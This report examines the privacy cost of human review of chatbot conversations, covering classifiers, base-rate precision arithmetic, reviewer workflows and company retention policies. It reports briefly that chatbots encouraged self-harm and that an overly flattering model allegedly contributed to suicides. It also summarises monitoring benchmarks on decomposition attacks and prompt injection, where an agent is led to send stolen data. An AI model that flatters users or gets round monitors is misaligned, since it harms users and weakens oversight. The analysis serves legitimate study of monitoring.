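# The privacy cost of human review in AI safety monitoring

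## Why AI companies read users' conversations

The companies that run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude store users' conversations with them. Software scans these conversations for signs of harm. In human review, people read some of the conversations, in whole or in part, on the companies' behalf. Companies do this partly to catch threats and abuse, and partly to improve later models' answers. Most of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users probably don't realize this happens, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an investigation of the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations.

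### What a conversation log holds

A conversation log contains more than typed questions. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists prompts, uploaded files and photos, recordings of spoken sessions, any screen the user has shared, the model's answers, and the intermediate steps it took to reach them. On a phone, Gemini may also collect contacts and call and message logs. Google gets the user's location from the device, the IP address, or the home and work addresses in the user's Google account. By default, Google keeps saved chats and the records derived from them for 18 months.

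Logs also contain information about people other than the user. Someone who asks for help with a letter to an ex-husband, or describes a child's worrying behavior, supplies details about a person who never used the app or agreed to have their information collected.

### Why software does not settle what a user means

Automated systems screen content first. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists several, including blocklists, reasoning models, classifiers and hash-matching. Classifiers score text or images for a given kind of content, such as threats or sexual abuse, while hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Users can also report content, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*. Any of these systems or reports can flag a conversation or account, which marks it for further review by a person or another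 system.

An automated flag does not establish why a user wrote a message. A novelist, a frightened parent, someone studying past attacks and someone planning a new one could all ask how a gunman got into a school. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up worrying signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance." Its statement does not include a figure for how often reviewers dismiss what the software flagged.

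The base rate, the share of all conversations that are harmful in the way a classifier is meant to detect, is low. Even a classifier that rarely errs can therefore flag many harmless conversations. These false positives lower its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are actually harmful.

A message can look innocent until someone reads it alongside what the same user wrote a week earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries," short notes a model writes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited period. In the company's internal tests on simulated high-risk conversations, its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long exchanges about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. These tests measured how well the chatbot replied, not whether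 software could decide whom to ban or report, so they do little to show that a human reader is unnecessary.

Ambiguous messages are a reason to use human reviewers, but the context needed to interpret them exposes more of the user's activity. Reviewers at OpenAI assess the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time as well as the flagged message.

### Three kinds of reading

OpenAI's help page on consumer data lists four reasons staff or outside providers may look at a user's content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to answer the user's support request, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Users can opt out of only the last. Public discussion often conflates abuse and security investigations, legal matters, and model improvement.

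| Kind of reading | What starts it | Who reads | Can the user opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review | A flag for possible harm or rule-breaking | Company staff, sometimes outside contractors | No |
| Model-improvement review | The company picks chats so that people can rate the AI's answers | Hundreds of contractors at OpenAI; trained reviewers, including outside ones, at Google; a small number of staff at Anthropic | Yes, in the settings |
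| Reading under legal compulsion | A court order or other legal demand | Company staff, then whoever obtained the order | No |

Model-improvement review is more routine. Cox reports that contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily rate and critique ChatGPT's replies, sometimes seeing the whole conversation. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. At Google, reviewers judge whether an answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful, and write a better one. Users of all three services can keep future chats out of this process by changing a setting or using a temporary or "incognito" chat. OpenAI also excludes business and education workspaces by default.

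The opt-outs have exceptions. If a Gemini user turns off the Keep Activity setting and then sends feedback about an answer, Google also receives up to 24 hours of the user's recent chats, which it may keep for three years once its teams have reviewed them. Safety review continues whether the setting is on or off. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, allows the company to use flagged conversations for model improvement even if the user has opted out, in order to detect harmful content better, enforce its policies or advance safety research.

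Reading under a court order is different because the reader may work for an opposing law firm or a prosecutor and have no duty to the company's users. This is not, strictly speaking, human review, but it draws on the same stored conversations. OpenAI deletes a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user clearing it, with exceptions, including for legal and security reasons.

Users probably don't understand any of this. A person who works with the ChatGPT prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analyzing their prompts. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 and found that 71% knew chatbots might use what they type to train the AI, though most of those said only that it was "probably" true. Someone who knows that an AI may learn from their messages may still not know that a person may read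 them. In Europe, a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court makes the company that collects the data responsible for telling users. Constantin (2026) applies this ruling to OpenAI's contractors in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*.

### What people tell chatbots

Health is the personal topic users raise most often. One in five American adults has used a chatbot for medical advice, one in ten for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, the share who use chatbots for emotional support is one in five, twice the overall figure, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

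In the Common Sense Media survey, 57% of the children who use AI had asked it about their health or body. The share rose from 42% at ages 9 to 12 to 75% at 16 and 17. Of the children who use AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly a third of all the children surveyed. About one in three teenagers had used AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner, for social interaction and relationships, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). That category included romantic interactions, role-play, friendship and emotional support.

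Estimates of how many young people bring their distress to a chatbot vary enormously:

- Nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had used one for mental health support, with much higher use among vulnerable groups, as Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports.
- In autumn 2025, 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had sought emotional support or advice, in Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*.
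- A national American study of adolescents and young adults, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, found that 19.2% had turned to chatbots when sad, nervous or stressed, the figure given by HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots*.
- Nearly two-thirds of 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17 used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, ran that survey, and NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported it.

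Differences in question wording probably explain much of the spread. A 15-year-old told NPR that he kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would survive a chemistry test. He would count toward the JED figure, but he might well not say he had sought mental health support. For American minors, the narrower questions suggest a figure between one in eight and one in three.

Some of these conversations concern suicide. The JED survey found that students who use AI when in distress more often report past suicidal thoughts and attempts, but it could not establish whether chatbots contribute or whether troubled students seek them out. Goulding (2026) reports in *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* that most of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had never told anyone. The chat log may therefore be the only record that the person was struggling.

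### What reading costs the user

The first loss of privacy is exposure to a stranger. It occurs when someone reads a confession meant for a machine, even if the reader never learns who wrote it and nothing further happens.

Identification is a separate harm. OpenAI withholds usernames from the contractors and tries to redact, or remove, personal details before they read, but it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. A town, an employer and a rare illness may be enough for re-identification, which means working out who a person is from a text or dataset stripped of identifying details. Users often type in such details themselves. *Majority of Teens Use AI Companion Chatbots Monthly*, from Particle.news, summarizes survey data in which about 24% of teenagers had given chatbots details such as a name or location. Safety review raises a different problem, because a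 company must know whose account it is to ban the user or alert the police.

Third, reading a conversation can have consequences for the user. OpenAI may close the account and any others the user holds. It may notify the parents of a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. It may also make a referral, which means passing information about a user to someone outside the company, such as the police. A user who was joking or drafting a thriller can appeal a ban, but an appeal can't undo a police visit.

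Companies may also keep a conversation longer once it has been flagged or reviewed. Anthropic ordinarily keeps chats for up to 30 days if the user has declined to let it train on them. If its safety systems flag a chat, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data*. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, with related data such as device type and location, even if the user deletes the originals. During that time, the material can leak or a court can order the company to hand it over.

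Finally, human review may deter some people from writing to a chatbot at all. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* notes that adolescents looked up mental health information online before chatbots existed partly because searching was anonymous and cheap. Four in ten American teenagers with a recent major depressive episode report receiving no mental health services. If teenagers come to expect that someone will read their messages, some may ask nobody, though the surveys above do not measure how many. The companies' own advice also discourages disclosure. OpenAI tells users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed, and Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* urges care with financial details and health records, although health is among the subjects people most often raise.

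### What it costs when nobody notices

The case for human review is that a reader might catch a planned attack, a child describing abuse, or a chatbot encouraging someone to die. The public usually hears of such conversations only after a disaster, as it did after the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Review meant to improve models can also bear on safety. The contractors in Cox's account were training ChatGPT to flatter users less, and lawsuits allege that an earlier, overly flattering model contributed to several suicides.

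AI companies would miss many problems if they waited for users to complain. In the Common Sense Media survey, 17% of children who use chatbots said one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, and 53% of those children had not told a trusted adult about the most recent time.

Public databases of AI incidents, which rely on news coverage, capture only a fraction of the harm and favor dramatic events reported in English, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They searched one such database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. For 2024 they found two cases. For 2025 they found twelve entries, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six of the twelve entries described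 individual people and three described safety tests, so most of that estimate probably comes from the other three, which were broader reports. One of those drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users, whom outsiders cannot observe.

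## How a conversation gets flagged, and how often wrongly

### The detection tools

The simplest tool is hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of files that someone has already identified as illegal. It can't detect newly made images. In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI says it checks every image and video that people upload to its consumer services against a database of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Unrelated pictures rarely share a hash, so a match is strong evidence that the file is known CSAM.

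To find new child abuse material, OpenAI also runs each upload through classifiers from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit. These flag uploads that resemble such material, so they can flag a parent's innocent bath-time photo. OpenAI temporarily removes whatever they flag, and a moderator then reviews it.

Blocklists are lists of forbidden terms or web addresses. Some of OpenAI's come from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks CSAM online, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). A list of drug names can flag a pharmacist as easily as a dealer, and it may miss a deliberate misspelling.

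Text classifiers handle varied wording better. OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use, scores text and images for categories such as harassment, self-harm, sexual content involving minors, and violence. The operator of a classifier like this has to choose the score at which it flags content. A lower threshold catches more of the real cases but also flags more of the harmless ones.

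Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering. Because they can process a whole conversation, they may recognize that a question about poison belongs to a detective story. They also cost much more to run than a small classifier, which is a reason to use them only on conversations a cheaper tool has already flagged. OpenAI lists both reasoning models and classifiers among its tools but doesn't say in what order it runs them.

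Users can file reports too, though these do little to uncover planned violence. The target of a threat on a social network can report it, but the only witness in a private chat with a chatbot is the person making the threat. Reports are better suited to bad answers from the chatbot, though even then companies may answer few of them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a September 2025 test in which the campaign group's researchers used a 13-year-old's account to report 20 harmful ChatGPT answers. Two weeks later, OpenAI had replied once, without saying which report it was replying to. The test measured only replies, so OpenAI may have read more of the reports than it answered.

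Some reading begins with no flag at all. OpenAI's investigators also search particular services for particular kinds of abuse, such as fraud.

### Watching for patterns

Many harmful projects look ordinary when each message is read alone. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic found a group of accounts that were all asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. It found them with its system for aggregate analysis, also called Clio at the time and since renamed Anthropic Insights. None of the individual conversations broke the rules, but Anthropic removed the accounts after staff had investigated.

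The same thing happens inside a single long conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a simulated case in which a user splits a password theft into small requests to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as email. The agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor would find little evidence of misuse in the opening request alone, but would be too late if it waited for the last step.

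To catch such patterns, software has to keep or summarize earlier conversations that seemed harmless at the time. A reviewer who checks the pattern has to open those conversations too, so one flag can expose weeks of unrelated chat.

Summaries reduce the amount of raw text used but introduce their own errors. In more than 4,000 internal evaluations, OpenAI's safety summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a company used such summaries to flag conversations as well as to guide the chatbot's replies, a mistaken summary could bias how its systems interpret everything the user wrote afterward.

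Longer histories also give a classifier more chances to be wrong. Suppose it flags one harmless message in 1,000 and its errors are independent. A harmless conversation of 50 messages then has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, chance of being flagged at least once. Real errors tend to cluster in the same conversations, which would lower that figure, but the error rate per conversation or per user can still be much higher than the rate per message.

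### Why most flags for rare threats are false

Suppose a company scans N conversations. A share p of them, the base rate, really are harmful. The classifier flags a share s of the harmful ones, its detection rate, which produces N × p × s true flags. It also flags a share f of the harmless ones, its false-positive rate, which produces N × (1 − p) × f false flags. Dividing the true flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

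precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When the base rate p is tiny, 1 − p is close to 1, so precision depends mostly on how the false-positive rate f compares with p. If only one conversation in 100,000 is a real threat, even a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 is a hundred times the base rate.

At that base rate, 100 million conversations would include 1,000 real threats. A classifier with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 900 of them, along with about 100,000 of the 99,999,000 harmless conversations. Its precision would be just under 0.9%, so reviewers who opened everything it flagged would read about 112 conversations for each real threat they found. The inputs in this example are illustrative and do not describe any company's system.

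A better detection rate would barely reduce the number of conversations reviewers open for each threat they find. Even if the classifier caught every threat, that number would still be 101. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% instead would bring it down to 12.

Wrongly flagged conversations also take up time that reviewers could spend on real threats. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, "a small team" reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

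### Adding a second filter

A company can put a second filter, perhaps a reasoning model, between the classifier and the reviewers. If this filter keeps 95% of the true flags and only 5% of the false ones, reviewers receive 855 real threats and about 5,000 harmless conversations, so they open about seven conversations for each real threat.

The second filter discards 45 real threats that the first had caught, bringing the total missed to 145 out of 1,000. Those 45 never reach the review queue, so nobody at the company would learn of them there.

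The calculation also assumes that the second filter clears 95% of the conversations the first one wrongly flagged. These are likely to be hard cases. A realistic thriller that sets off a classifier may well set off a reasoning model too, especially if the company trained both on similar examples. The last column below shows the result if the second filter clears only half of the false flags.

| | First filter only | Second filter clears 95% of false flags | Second filter clears 50% of false flags |
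|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats passed to reviewers | 900 | 855 | 855 |
| Harmless conversations passed to reviewers | about 100,000 | about 5,000 | about 50,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 14.6% | 1.7% |
| Conversations opened per real threat | 112 | 7 | 59 |
| Real threats missed | 100 | 145 | 145 |

Most of the privacy benefit therefore depends on how much the two filters' errors overlap. To measure the overlap, a company would have to run the second filter on the first one's mistakes, because testing each filter separately wouldn't show it.

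Microsoft researchers have built a real two-stage filter, though for a different purpose. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for eight risky behaviors in chatbots' replies, such as claiming to be conscious or presenting the chatbot as better than human company. They set a simple classifier to catch at least 90% of cases in their tuning data, then had a language model judge only the replies it flagged. On replies that a person had labeled, 86% of the combined filter's flags were correct, and it caught 76% of the risky replies. With the language model alone, 80% of flags were correct and 78% of the risky replies were caught. Adding the first stage removed some false flags but lost a few true ones, the same tradeoff as in the worked example. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the first stage cut the number of calls to the language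 model by 97.1%.

The system would probably do worse in practice than these figures suggest. The researchers chose the labeled replies partly to include enough examples of each behavior, so the behaviors were more common there than in ordinary chats, where precision would be lower. The filter also read what the AI wrote, and working out what a user intends may be harder.

### Crisis is much more common than planned violence

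The base rate depends heavily on what the company is looking for. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of three kinds of crisis:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent (messages: any suicidal thoughts or intent) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
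| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

A rate of 0.15% is 150,000 people in every 100 million weekly users, and 150 times the base rate in the threat example. If the same illustrative classifier scored users instead of conversations, its precision for suicidal planning would be about 57%, compared with 0.9% for threats. Most flags would be right, but a small team could not read them all. A company can more easily respond to suicidal users through the chatbot's replies, such as by showing a crisis line, than by having someone open every conversation.

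The estimates come from imperfect detection. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 0.1% of users even if none of them were ill, which is more than the 0.07% OpenAI estimated for psychosis and mania. To measure a rate that low, OpenAI would need a much more accurate classifier or a correction for false flags. It gave no error margins and warned that small differences in method can change the numbers significantly. It also acknowledged that to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, "we have to tolerate some false positives."

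### Errors that researchers have measured

The most specific public evidence on a chatbot company's own classifiers comes from Anthropic. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then grouped similar conversations and compared each group's average score with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated at 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

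The classifiers often wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs. The researchers suspected that the personal details made these requests look like attempts to track or target someone, which Anthropic bans. The classifiers also flagged harmless programming questions about security or networking. They flagged combat statistics for creatures in the fantasy role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons too, evidently because the lists of swords, attacks and damage scores looked violent.

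The classifiers also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unconstrained role-plays on sensitive themes. Users did not necessarily get what they wanted when a conversation went unflagged, because Claude might have refused the request.

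The study is good evidence about which kinds of conversation caused errors, but much weaker evidence about how often errors occurred. It measured errors against another model's classifications rather than a person's, so it would miss any mistakes the two systems shared. It includes no overall precision or false-positive rate. Anthropic has also had two years to fix the errors it found.

A CV contains a name, an address and an employment history, so a reviewer who reads a wrongly flagged one could easily identify the person it describes.

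### What the monitoring benchmarks measure

Academic benchmarks provide more numbers, but their test conditions are very different from those of a consumer chatbot. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks. Some transcripts contained decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. Others contained prompt injection, in which someone hides a harmful instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email.

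Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on decomposition attacks and 0.99 on prompt injection. The score is the AUC, the probability that a monitor rates a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on prompt injection. All the monitors were poor at identifying when a decomposition attack became harmful.

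A monitor with a high AUC can still have low precision in real use. In the main set of decomposition transcripts, about half were harmful (582 of 1,165). The researchers recognized that misuse is rare in reality, so they avoided measures that depend on the base rate and reported how many attacks a monitor caught while wrongly flagging fewer than 10% of harmless transcripts. That ceiling is 100 times the false-positive rate in the worked example. At 10%, a company scanning 100 million conversations would wrongly flag about 10 million, and reviewers would open roughly 11,000 conversations for each real threat.

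The benchmark also builds on an earlier one, DecomposedHarm (2025), which found that mixing unrelated harmless tasks into an attack made it harder to recognize. Real users also change the subject often, without meaning to hide anything.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict that an AI system is about to act unethically. It calculates precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, by assuming that 8% of all cases are harmful. The researchers called a monitor informative if it missed no more than 25% of harmful cases and had a precision of at least 70%. None of the models they tested met both thresholds, which they described as lenient.

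Even a model that just met both thresholds would be of little use for finding rare threats. By the formula above, its false-positive rate would be about 2.8%. At a base rate of one in 100,000, reviewers would open about 3,700 conversations for each real threat they found. Predicting an AI system's behavior is a different task from judging a user's intent, so the comparison is better evidence about the thresholds than about any company's classifiers.

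### Counting the misses means reading more conversations

A company can estimate precision from the conversations its reviewers already open. Estimating how many threats it misses is harder, because someone has to look through unflagged conversations.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes how researchers did this for a mental health support chatbot. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing how the software had assessed them. The researchers wanted an upper limit on how often a user showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and received no crisis resources. They used the "rule of three": if a random sample of n cases contains no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 600 conversations, that limit is 0.5%.

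A limit of 0.5% is informative for a service where distress is common. For planned violence on a general chatbot it would be nearly useless, because it would be consistent with up to 500,000 missed threats in 100 million conversations. To show by this method that missed threats make up less than one in 100,000 conversations, a company would need people to read 300,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no missed threats. That is about three times the number of false flags in the worked example, and almost all of the conversations read would come from users who had given no cause for suspicion. Companies could read far fewer by sampling more heavily from conversations that software scores as borderline, but they would then learn little about threats that the software rates as safe.

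### The figures companies leave out

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports, between January and June 2026. The company also made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not say how many users or conversations they came from. Neither the transparency page nor the company's account of the referrals gives the number of conversations its software flagged, the number a person opened, or the share of those that turned out to be harmful.

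The written parts of OpenAI's EU reports don't give an error rate. The 2024 report, under a heading for accuracy and the "possible rate of error," describes a 42% improvement in the company's moderation model on an internal test. It doesn't give the starting point, so a reader can't turn that into an error rate. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* gives no error rates and refers readers to separate data tables. It also explains that the company may count several actions against one piece of content and classes some warnings as suspensions, so the number of actions is not the number of harmful conversations.

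An accuracy figure wouldn't show how often flags are wrong either. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for its moderation in the first half of 2025. Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are correct, and when harm is rare, nearly all correct decisions are ones to leave harmless content alone. The classifier in the worked example is 99.9% accurate, although more than 99% of its flags are false. A program that never flagged anything would be more accurate, at 99.999%.

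Outsiders can't work out the missing figures themselves because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, they rarely know even how many conversations take place. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 that will cover the second half of 2026 and include "relevant data" on its safeguards. According to Rijo, the company has not said which measures the report will include.

European law may require OpenAI to disclose more. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that from January 2027 OpenAI will face independent audits and requests for data from approved researchers. But the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and they consider it unsettled whether those duties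 cover ordinary chats, which contain most of the private material.

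## What happens when a flagged conversation reaches a reviewer

Suppose a man has been telling ChatGPT about his divorce for two months. He has mentioned his drinking, a custody hearing and the pills he takes to sleep. One night he writes that his wife's lawyer "has it coming" and asks how long a parking garage keeps its security footage, and software flags the conversation. In April 2026, OpenAI described what its staff do with a flag like this one.

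### The first reading

A trained reviewer reads the flagged messages in context and decides whether they break OpenAI's rules and whether the user might commit violence. If neither seems likely, the reviewer can dismiss the flag or give it a low priority. Otherwise OpenAI can act against the account or pass the case on for closer review.

The man's two messages look like planning when read alone, but ten minutes earlier he might have written that someone had hit his car in that garage and that he was about to report the lawyer to the state bar. A reviewer who reads the whole chat can then clear him. If he gave that explanation a week earlier, the reviewer will find it only by opening older conversations, which also mention the drinking, the pills and whatever he has said about his children.

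OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information but doesn't specify which details they see at this stage. According to its *Europe privacy policy*, the company may hold a user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and IP address. A reviewer needs none of these to judge what the man meant, though his messages may identify him anyway.

Context can also count against a user. A reviewer who learns that the man drinks and may lose custody of his children could read the same words as more threatening. OpenAI considers past violations when it chooses a penalty, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*, so a warning given in error could lead to a harsher penalty later.

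The amount of extra reading depends heavily on when reviewers open the older chats. With the illustrative classifier in the previous section, reviewers would open 112 conversations for every real threat. If they also read ten older chats by each flagged user, they would open 1,232. If they read the flagged conversation first and could dismiss 80% of flags on that basis, opening older chats only for the rest, the total would fall to about 336. OpenAI's description doesn't specify the order, so its reviewers' practice could be closer to either case.

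### Bans, investigations and appeals

When OpenAI finds an offense that merits a ban, it aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones. For lesser violations it can issue a warning, limit the account or prevent the user from sharing certain content.

A reviewer can ban a user without knowing who they are. The account could appear on screen only as a number, while software matches it to the person's other accounts. OpenAI doesn't say how it makes those matches or whether reviewers see the details used to make them.

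When a case suggests serious real-world harm, OpenAI staff investigate it in more depth, using structured criteria to assess the level of risk. Only a limited subset of cases reaches this stage. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult ones, although the company doesn't say whether they read the chats or a colleague's summary. If the danger to others seems credible and imminent, OpenAI notifies the police, and at that point it needs the user's identity.

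Shared criteria should make two investigators more likely to reach the same decision about the same chat. OpenAI keeps its criteria for police referrals flexible because someone planning an attack may never tell ChatGPT the target, the weapon and the date. That is a reasonable concern, but flexibility leaves more to each investigator's judgment. OpenAI's statement doesn't include the criteria, so outsiders can't tell how the company would classify the man in the garage.

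If OpenAI bans him, it "may" notify him of the reasons, and he can appeal by email or through customer support. To get the ban reversed, he might have to explain the divorce and the bar complaint, and perhaps attach a photo of the damaged car. This would add more private material to the file. OpenAI doesn't say whether someone other than the original reviewer handles the appeal.

Appeals cover only enforcement decisions. If a reviewer reads the man's conversation and dismisses the flag, he has nothing to appeal and may never find out that anyone read it. Most flags for rare threats are probably false, so most of the people whose chats reviewers open over such threats will be in this position.

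### How five companies compare

OpenAI has described its process in more detail than most of its competitors, but other companies are more specific on some points. The table is based on OpenAI's policies of May and June 2026, Google's privacy pages of March and May, Anthropic's policy in force since July 8, Meta's policy as updated on July 23, and Microsoft's FAQ for its consumer chatbot, Copilot.

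| Company | Who reads flagged chats | What prompts the reading | Can the reader see whose account it is? | How long the company keeps flagged material | Does deleting the chat or opting out of training prevent safety review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trained reviewers | An automated flag or a user's report | Unclear | No stated period for banned content or for scores | No; it may keep banned content after deletion |
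| Anthropic | Designated trust and safety staff | A suspected breach of its usage policy | Unclear | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years | No; it may keep flagged chats after deletion |
| Google | Staff and outside reviewers | A suspected breach of its terms, or a need to protect users and the public | Not if the reader works for an outside provider; otherwise unclear | Reviewed chats up to 3 years; scores unclear | No; it keeps reviewed chats after deletion |
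| Microsoft | Unclear | A suspected breach of its code of conduct | Unclear | Unclear; ordinary chats 18 months by default | No opt-out; effect of deletion unclear |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No fixed period | Unclear |

Temporary chats can still undergo safety review. OpenAI deletes them within 30 days but may keep them longer for safety or legal reasons. Google keeps them with the user's account for 72 hours and may use them, with help from human reviewers, to protect the public.

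Google removes the link to a user's account before it sends a chat to an outside provider. This protects the user's identity but makes the reviewed copy harder for the user to delete, because it is no longer connected to their account. Anthropic also removes the link to a user's ID before people read chats to improve its models, but doesn't describe the same step for safety review.

Anthropic's rules on who may receive flagged material have broadened. According to the company's page on how it protects personal data, only designated members of its trust and safety team may see consumer chats, and only when they need to for an investigation. But ConductAtlas's comparison of the old and new privacy policies shows that the July 2026 version added investigations of safety problems and rule-breaking to the reasons Anthropic may share personal data with service providers. The new wording could cover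 outside contractors who read flagged chats, but it doesn't establish that any do, since a service provider might only supply software. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the change more generally, as added clarity about when the company may share data with third parties.

Microsoft works with external research organizations that can review Copilot logs for other purposes, such as learning how people search for extremist material. People both inside and outside Microsoft may therefore read the chats in those logs.

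Meta's terms are the least specific. Its policy lets it decide case by case how long to keep information, in some instances for "an extended period of time," according to ConductAtlas. Meta's review of a person's interactions with its AI may be "automated or manual," according to the policy wording quoted in Inshorts' *What does Meta's privacy policy say as workers claim they saw recordings*. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta uses outside contractors to read chatbot conversations, though it is unclear whether they also handle safety flags.

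For its Quest headsets, Meta keeps stored voice recordings and transcripts of conversations with its AI for up to a year, and deletes accidental recordings within 90 days of detecting them. It changes the pitch of the recordings it sends for human review so that reviewers are less likely to recognize the speaker. Changing the pitch does not hide a name or address that the speaker says aloud.

### What happens to flagged chats that turn out to be harmless

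Anthropic's two-year retention period begins with an automated flag, without a person having to confirm it. The company's storage page doesn't mention a shorter period for chats that a reviewer clears. If a classifier wrongly flags someone's CV, as Anthropic's classifiers did in the company's 2024 study, the text could remain on its servers for two years and the classifier's score for seven.

A score reveals less than the conversation it came from, which may be why Anthropic keeps it longer. But it can still be sensitive, because a high score for self-harm or child abuse, attached to an account, suggests something serious about the user even after the company has deleted the text that could show the score was wrong.

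OpenAI's retention rules are harder to interpret. Its policy states that if the company bans content or an account, it "may retain that data for to protect our services" from abuse. The *US privacy policy* and the European version both contain this broken phrase, which seems to be missing a length of time. The policy's examples of data kept longer don't include flagged chats that reviewers dismiss, but it also permits longer retention for safety and security reasons in general, which could include them.

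Companies have good reasons to keep some flagged material. A company that deleted a chat right after banning its author couldn't check the decision on appeal, and it might miss a user who comes back with a new account or an attack spread over several weeks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* justifies storing business customers' data on the grounds that detection has to connect activity across time and accounts.

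These reasons are much stronger for a banned account than for a chat that a reviewer has cleared. A company could delete cleared chats within days and keep those from banned accounts until the time for an appeal has passed. It would then lose some early signs of a pattern that looked innocent at first. How much this matters depends on how often cleared chats later help reveal a real threat, which the companies' retention policies don't state.

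A wrongly flagged chat could also help Anthropic improve its safety models, since it is an example of a mistake the next classifier should avoid. The user can't opt out of having the chat used this way.

### What keeps reviewers from misusing what they read

Companies describe several internal controls, each of which prevents a different kind of misuse. Restricting access to people who need it keeps most employees from looking up a celebrity or a former partner. Anthropic blocks its employees from consumer chats by default, with exceptions for rule enforcement and for users who agree to share a chat when they send feedback. It also uses a separate version of its aggregate analysis tool for safety work, whose results staff can trace back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorized people can see those results, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while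 protecting user data?*

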